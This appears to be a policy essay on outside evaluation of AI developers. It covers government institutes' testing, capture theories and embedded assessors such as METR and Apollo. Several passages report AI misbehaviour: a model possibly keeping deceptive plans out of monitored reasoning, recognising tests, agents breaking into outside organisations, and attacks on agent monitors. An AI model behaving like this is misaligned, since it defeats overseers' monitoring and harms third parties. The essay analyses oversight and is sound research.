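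However, nearly everything the public knows about these findings comes from the two companies. UK AISI's short statement and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both direct readers to the companies' posts for the results. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but the institute's statement contains no such judgment. The companies probably describe the fixes accurately, because officials could contradict a false account. Outsiders still have no list of any flaws that the testers reported and the companies left unfixed.

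### The Mythos Preview evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

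UK AISI published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The most demanding test the model passed was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps in nine stages and aims to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

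Anthropic could have built a similar simulation and reported a similar score, but outsiders would have had little reason to believe that its interest in selling its models hadn't influenced the result. UK AISI sells no models, and it had used the same simulation on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic had run the comparison, OpenAI could fairly have asked how hard Anthropic had tried to get good results from a competitor's models.

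A public evaluator can also compare developers over several years. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

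UK AISI also noted that its simulated network had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model succeeded in three of only ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

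By May, Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that it had failed in April, in 3 of 10. The improvement seems to come from a different version of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and credits the stronger one with the "Cooling Tower" successes. If that is right, UK AISI's first published scores were for a weaker model than the one the partners were already using.

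UK AISI's published results helped Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, to confirm part of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview and question another part. Using these scores and those from other tests, Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a plausible range of three to 13 months), mainly in exploiting known weaknesses in software. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding weaknesses, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found a single minor flaw.

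It is less clear how much of this required joint work. UK AISI did not state when its access began or what Anthropic supplied besides the model. Since the model was never on general sale, UK AISI presumably needed Anthropic's consent. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic later withheld consent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

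### Joint training

Supporters of long collaborations expect staff on both sides to learn from them. Anthropic argues that sustained work lets outside teams develop "deep system expertise" and find more complex flaws than they could in a single test. OpenAI expects governments to use their hands-on experience to write better technical guidance. In the 2025 work, staff at the two companies and the two institutes learned on the job, through regular meetings and, in Anthropic's case, daily contact at critical times. None of the four organizations mentions secondments or courses in its account of that work.

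Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is a more detailed example. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, generated hundreds of artificial test conversations from examples NNSA had provided, and sent the results back for NNSA to check. The two sides repeated this several times.

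Each contributed something the other lacked, and probably neither could have done the whole job alone. Anthropic learned which signs mattered to weapons specialists without learning the secrets behind them, and NNSA could check the classifier without seeing users' private conversations.

In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all conversations correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate would matter. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, finding no false alarms would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, if one real nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would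 raise about 30 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught.

The classifier did raise some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on real traffic. It flagged discussions of events in the Middle East, but a further automated step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know that it was running. The company considers it effective but gives no error rates for real use. The artificial test has a further problem, because NNSA supplied both the list behind the classifier and the examples behind the test conversations. A dangerous line of questioning that its experts had overlooked would probably be missing from both.

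Evaluators can also practise joint testing without a developer. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on three standard benchmarks, and their experts met weekly. According to NIST, the institutes knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to be very informative, but used them because the aim was to learn how to run a joint test.

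Shared software also spreads skills. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and US AISI used it to build the agents for its hacking tests of o1. In June 2026, UK AISI announced that it was releasing more of its research software. Common tools save time and make results easier to compare, but a fault in one can mislead everyone who uses it.

None of these accounts measures what the evaluators learned. An institute could measure this fairly by giving the same model to two groups of its staff, only one of which had worked closely with the developer. The model would have hidden flaws, some known to the developer and some planted without its knowledge. If the group that had worked with the developer found more flaws of both kinds, the collaboration would have made them better evaluators. If they found more of the known flaws but fewer of the planted ones, they would have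 picked up the developer's habits along with its knowledge, which is how cultural capture could begin.

### Fixing flaws and judging risk

Critics of joint review can accept all these successes and still object that fixing flaws makes a product safer but gives little indication of how many flaws remain, or whether the remaining danger is low enough for release. OpenAI's work with UK AISI also dealt with biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", so testing could have missed a harmful use that those policies left out.

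Supporters reasonably reply that the institutes expressly declined in 2024 to say whether the models were safe, and that a review that removes real weaknesses is worth having even if it doesn't show whether a model is safe. That justifies the work, but it doesn't support a developer or minister who cites the work as proof of safety.

Joint testers could better estimate how many flaws remain in a model if they did some of their work separately. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one institute finds 12 flaws and another, working separately, finds 10, six of which are on both lists. The second institute has found half of the first one's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all of them, which puts the total near 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

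This estimate depends on the teams searching independently. If both start from the developer's list of known weaknesses, they will tend to find the same flaws. With nine flaws in common instead of six, the calculation gives a total of about 13, the number they have already found, so the product seems to have none left. Anthropic gave government testers its documented vulnerabilities, which was a sensible way to find more flaws quickly but makes any such estimate of the remaining flaws too low. An institute that wanted both quick results and a reliable estimate could give the documents to one team and withhold them from another until that team had finished.

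## The case that joint review makes evaluators dependent

An institute can hide a developer's list of known weaknesses from one of its own teams, but it still needs the developer to hand over the model. Critics of joint review expect this dependence to affect what evaluators look for and what they are willing to publish, even if everyone is honest. They draw on three older theories of how industries influence the officials who oversee them, though these do not all fit AI testing equally well.

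### Three theories of capture

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the state runs that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit. A firm can want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Established firms usually prefer control of entry to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The public loses more than the industry gains, but voters can't vote on each measure and have to leave such decisions to representatives.

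Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since it was created in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where rail freight travelled less far. He found that each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail freight journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheeled trucks. States with more trucks on farms and better roads also allowed heavier vehicles, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation in limits between states. The link with better roads could also arise if states were simply protecting weak roads from damage.

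Later readers have qualified Stigler's theory. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture."

A large AI developer might welcome a compulsory review that a small rival couldn't afford. The current American arrangements offer little of this advantage because they are voluntary. For now, a developer can gain something closer to an endorsement, because it can tell customers and ministers that government experts have tested its model.

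In Wagner's theory of information capture, a company can get its way without persuading anyone, by sending an agency more information than its staff and other groups can handle. This can happen even if officials are neither greedy nor easily impressed. An American agency drafting a rule must consider everything people send it, and a well-funded company can send a great deal. Agency staff run short of time, and poorer groups drop out because they can't keep up with the technical detail.

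Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But they measured what commenters cited, not how far the comments changed the final rules. CAISI's reviews also take place in private, where rival groups cannot submit anything.

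AI evaluators are more likely to have too little information they can check than too much information to process. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on an agency that acts in good faith but depends on the industry's information and lacks "the means or ability to review that information skeptically". An evaluator could have both problems if a developer sent it hundreds of pages of documents but gave it no way to verify the few figures that mattered.

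According to Kwak's theory of cultural capture, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, people of higher status, and people they know. He supports this with experiments in which the group or the status was arbitrary. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, participants offered more money to the supposed "stars" of a trivia quiz, whom the researchers had in effect picked at random.

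This could happen in AI, where evaluators and developers' researchers often have the same training and read the same papers, and some are former colleagues. The developer's staff also know the model best, which gives them status in any argument about a test result. The influences Kwak describes can also work in the public's favour. He contrasts bank supervisors with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment and then try to live up to that image of themselves. Somebody who gives up a company salary to test AI for dangers probably has a similar motive. But many of the developers' researchers say they also joined for the sake of safety, so an evaluator may come to see them as allies.

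None of this is easy to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that data on social ties are hard to find.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society groups and funders, and four with European and British think-tank staff. They did not contact current employees of companies that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each person a list of possible channels of influence, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most at the time.

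| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' own safety policies become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and events with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply its computing |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of how they trained a model |
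| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to the people who build AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promise money to candidates who share their views |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send NIST many comments on its AI risk framework |

The interviewees' most common answers apply well to joint review. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military has more statistics and can always produce others. An evaluator who accepts a developer's thresholds and test scores as the terms of discussion is in much the same position. By contrast, the flood of information that Wagner describes came up in only one interview.

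Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes for finance. They mostly worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed using policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run cost billions of dollars.

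Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings and informal pressure, which leave few public records. They can show which channels of influence exist and how informed people believe those channels work, but not how often a channel changes a decision. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting 15 times, but that count doesn't measure how powerful it is compared with information overload. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and the list they handed out may have prompted some of the answers. They also asked about lawmaking and regulation in general, at a time when the American institute was only just starting work. Their findings give critics good reasons to examine CAISI and UK AISI, but no evidence about how either has behaved.

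### The bargain behind voluntary access

The strongest argument for dependence is that evaluators rely on developers for access to models. Where that access is voluntary, a developer could respond to a harsh public report by withholding its next model. Even a conscientious evaluator may therefore hold back criticism, without being flattered or promised a job.

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw shortly before a model's release. Publishing the finding would do 10 units of good, by warning customers and putting pressure on the company. Telling only the company would do 6, because the company would fix most of the problem but nobody else would learn of it. The evaluator also hopes to test four more of the company's models, each test worth 5 units, so future access is worth 20. If publication carries a 30 per cent chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 6 units, which reduces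 the net value of publishing to 4, below the 6 from a private warning. The private warning is better whenever the chance of losing access is above 20 per cent.

Nobody here has acted in bad faith. The company hasn't threatened anyone, and the evaluator may be right that raising problems privately does the most good. But its silence makes its other reports less reliable for outsiders. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and the evaluator finds them all but publishes only half. Outsiders see 90 models with no reported flaw. Ten of those had a flaw, which the company may or may not have fixed, and outsiders can't tell which ten. The incentive to stay quiet also grows as access becomes more useful, so an evaluator that learns a great deal from each test has the most to lose by being blunt.

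The developer also loses if it withdraws, because it gives up free expert testing and invites the suspicion that it is hiding something. An evaluator can also reduce its dependence by testing models after their release. If a late test is worth 3 of the original 5 units, an evaluator that loses early access to four models loses only 8 units, and it should publish unless the chance of losing access is above 50 per cent.

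The evidence on whether evaluators hold back criticism is mixed. The reports that Anthropic withheld models from UK AISI show that access can end, which is enough for the argument. Showing that a company withdrew access as punishment would take separate evidence. One critic of the evaluators says insiders told him that they could not publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to their models. This supports the theory directly, but it is second-hand and anonymous. However, the American and British institutes reported in 2024 that they could usually defeat the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic gave both of them deeper access the following year, so an unflattering report doesn't always end the relationship.

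An evaluator with a legal right to test loses nothing by being blunt, because the developer can't refuse access. Publishing is then worth the full 10 units, compared with 6 for a private warning. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this position because it can demand information and access to a model, though confidentiality rules limit what it may tell the public.

A company with a legal duty to cooperate can still do so grudgingly, by answering only the question asked, using every day of the deadline and no longer volunteering explanations. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies might stonewall or "slow-walk" official inquiries in this way. If such behaviour reduced the value of each later test from 5 units to 4, even an evaluator certain that a harsh report would provoke it would lose only 4 units over four models. Publishing would then be exactly as good as a private warning.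 A legal right therefore removes most of the pressure in this example. But it doesn't change shared habits of thought, and a body with real power over releases gives the industry more reason to try to capture it, as Stigler would have predicted.

### Staff, pay and computing

Some staff moves from developers to the institutes are well documented. Paul Christiano, the US AI Safety Institute's head of safety, had worked at OpenAI, and UK AISI has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Moves in the other direction matter more for capture, because an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please it. There seems to be no public count of how many people have left either institute for a developer, or how soon they left after testing that developer's models.

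The best-known cases involve people who worked on laws and policy. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also describes former policymakers who later advised or worked for AI companies. These cases show that companies value government experience, but an evaluator might behave differently from a political aide.

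The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Two did not consider it a major issue at the time. Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry, and a fourth thought that movement between government and industry might eventually reach the level of the defence sector. An evaluator who wants a job with a developer may soften a report, or may look harder for flaws, since finding them is the skill the developer would be paying for. AI evaluation lacks the decades of records that researchers have used to try to measure such effects in banking and auditing.

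The pay gap is probably large, since developers can offer shares as well as high salaries. CAISI's annual budget is $10 million. If each member of staff cost $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A developer could hire away several of its best testers at little expense relative to its budget. Wei and colleagues suggest better government salaries and working conditions, and stricter enforcement of limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving.

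There is even less information about how much evaluators rely on developers' computing. A closed model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so an outside tester needs the company to keep the service running. The company may also be able to see the test questions, unless the terms or the technical arrangements prevent it. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which should reduce this risk, but the public doesn't know how much of its work happens there. Evaluators' dependence on developers' tools varies. In 2025, UK AISI needed OpenAI's prototype safeguards and Anthropic's classifier scores, but it runs its tests with its own Inspect software.

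### Are evaluators part of the industry?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that evaluations do more harm than good. They make three main claims. First, evaluations can prevent harm only if a law forces companies to act on bad results, and work on evaluations draws money and talent away from the campaign for such a law. Second, evaluations put the burden on the public to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Third, evaluators claim to be independent although they rely on companies for access, call them partners and hire their former staff.

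Defenders of evaluation answer the first claim by pointing to existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. They add that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so the institutes' work makes stronger laws easier to pass. They compare this with American drug regulation. In 1962, after decades of weaker laws and a public scandal, the Food and Drug Administration gained the power to require companies to prove that their drugs worked. The comparison supports building expertise early, but it also suggests that expertise wasn't enough without public anger, which an evaluator could delay by reassuring the public too readily.

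The defenders' reply on the burden of proof is weaker. They say that in countries such as the United States and Britain, people may generally do what no law forbids, so the burden falls on those who want a restriction. That describes current law, which the campaigners want to change. But the campaigners' complaint is about who should have to prove what, so it would apply equally to an evaluator with no ties to the industry.

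Defenders argue that some movement of staff is unavoidable because expertise is scarce. Financial regulators hire people who understand markets, and many of them have worked on Wall Street. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* warned more broadly that policy made without the industry would be "ignorant" rather than independent. The campaigners accept that a few senior recruits from industry can be useful, but they object to the combination of recruitment, friendships, shared funders and dependence on access.

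The two sides also disagree about how much personal ties prove. Critics have emphasised that Christiano once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even a reader who agreed with the campaigners' main argument called this innuendo, because it was nine years ago, and a defender of evaluation pointed out that housemates can disagree. The critics replied that evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely, and that outsiders have to use weak evidence when the organisations reveal so little. If close friends were twice as likely as strangers to go easy on a company, and a stranger had a one-in-20 chance of doing so, nine friends in ten would still do the job properly. The added risk would be a good reason to keep a friend from leading a particular review, but only weak evidence that any particular report is wrong.

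Neither side of this argument can say much about the evaluators' actual decisions. A defender of joint review conceded that evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism than their friendships with people in the industry. It is also easier to fix, because Congress or Parliament could give an evaluator a right of access but couldn't prevent its staff from knowing people in the industry.

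### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss would want stronger evidence than this before calling an evaluator captured. They warn that plausibility "lies quite a distance from proof" and give an example from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected. Many claims about AI evaluators are similar predictions.

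Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a critic must show that the industry deliberately moved a decision away from the public interest. Shared views and close contact may explain how that happened, but they don't establish that it did. A correlation between decisions and an industry's interests, such as the one Stigler found for trucks, doesn't establish it either, although *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) traces several generations of research that relied on such evidence. Wallach, in a review of their book, calls the standard exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss admit, in a footnote, that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest, but even there they find the evidence weaker than most people assume.

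Other researchers use the term "capture" much more readily. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues count 249 instances of capture mechanisms and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. One of the two most common categories they found covers companies that broke laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, or stretched the meaning of those laws. That may be serious misconduct, but a company can break a law without influencing the agency that enforces it. The count also doesn't show how many decisions would have been different without these mechanisms.

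No AI case on the public record meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, and those involving government evaluators fall well short. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research spares developers some embarrassment, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it, and the White House has itself favored secrecy. Cédric O's lobbying was clearly deliberate action by industry, but it targeted a law, and people reasonably disagree about whether lighter rules for a European company would have served the public.

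The White House's testing framework is a better candidate for capture. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the finished version reportedly lets developers initially judge for themselves whether they are building a covered model, which suits them. To show capture, a critic would have to establish that the companies pressed for this arrangement, that officials would otherwise have chosen something stricter, and that the stricter version would have served the public better, even if some companies might have refused to take part. A critic could settle the first two points with the successive drafts and the companies' comments, but the White House has not released them.

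## The case for independent assessors inside the developer

When only an evaluator and a developer know what a review found, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator held anything back. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third participant, which they called tripartism. A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company. An industry that wanted lenient treatment would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that an industry might do so, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the position.

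The protection this offers depends on where the third participant gets its information. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of misleading the regulator about a product, and the same chance of misleading the third participant. It will mislead both about once in 25 times if they investigate separately, but nearly one time in five if they rely on the same company report.

In AI, the third participant is usually an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access inside a developer, sometimes nearly as much as an employee has. Embedded assessors have no legal rights like those in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, and they see only what the developer agrees to show them. But they can be shown training records and internal tools that a government evaluator testing only the finished model may never see.

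### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In the first of these reports, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the unredacted draft, a critique by another team at Anthropic, and samples of data from the company's safety tests.

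METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down deceptive plans in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to keep its plans out of the text the company monitors. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report that someone with only the first draft would have had no reason to doubt.

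METR's interviews were a weaker check. METR asked to question employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency. If one in ten of the relevant staff had known of a serious error, a single interview would probably have missed it. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used to train the newer models.

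METR saw the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and thought the cuts were justified because the passages concerned training methods and differences between models. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. METR thought the model might pursue simple ones without writing anything down, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

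METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five redacted passages and put more than two dozen questions to the company. It agreed that the risk was very low but had two main objections. The model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved accordingly. There was also little evidence on the limits of what the model could do, because Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR was concerned that they might have felt pressure to change them.

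METR returned to the survey in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It had learned that one of those five never directly gave the negative answer Anthropic counted. The most reassuring answer on the form was only that the chance was below 50 per cent, so all 16 employees could have ticked that box while believing the chance was 40 per cent. METR also objected that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because AI could greatly accelerate research while humans still directed it.

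METR called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate" but accepted its conclusion, because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence. METR (2026) published its original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original. Readers could therefore see the mistakes the company had made before it had a chance to fix them.

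Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews METR published that spring but did not. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared.

Anthropic's next risk report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026. According to a blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it disclosed that the company had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and again gave Anthropic a veto. For the review of the other section, published two weeks later, METR also had extensive internal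 data, and Anthropic could redact but not veto.

That later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), probably contains METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company is late to recognise that a model has crossed such a threshold, it has less time to prepare for the danger.

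METR has also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found other vulnerabilities.

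### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outsiders under much greater time pressure after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's August account of the investigation described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading them all over six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each. The investigators had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

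The investigators deserve credit for admitting this. They had unusual access to a serious incident, but too little time to use it properly. With a longer stay, they could have read more of the important messages themselves and checked samples of what the AI agents had reported. Six days might be enough to confirm that something happened and form a theory of why, but it is hardly enough to rule out that something else happened too.

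Developers can make the same mistake with their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 records of tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. The search found three break-ins at outside organisations but missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic's staff discovered the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth break-in in them. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The outside assessor helped before it had read anything, because the company had to prepare for its questions.

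### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, and the company soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

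Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

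Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR has to keep the team separate even from its other researchers who work with Anthropic. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents the six from asking most of their METR colleagues to check their reasoning.

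The other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- Assessors at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- At the second level they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The third level, which so far only METR has reached, adds access like an employee's.

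SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This gives a new assessor time to prove that it can keep secrets, but also a reason to avoid upsetting the company while it waits to move up a level.

The consulting firm Accenture has a larger and less settled role. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported in September that the details were still "being worked out".

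### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. The table summarises their tasks and access, based on the company's descriptions in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and on Mother Jones.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, records of suspicious behaviour, approved staff |
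| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, its monitoring systems | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how trained models behave | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |

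Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The agreement on the monitoring assessment is still preliminary.

Apollo has published the clearest terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and write two public reports, which will also cover the questions they couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

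What employees tell Apollo is harder to use, because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer said that the company had switched off a monitoring system for a week, for example, Apollo would need records of the shutdown or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. The rule keeps mistaken gossip out of a public report, and refusing to confirm something true would do OpenAI some harm. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to attest to something.

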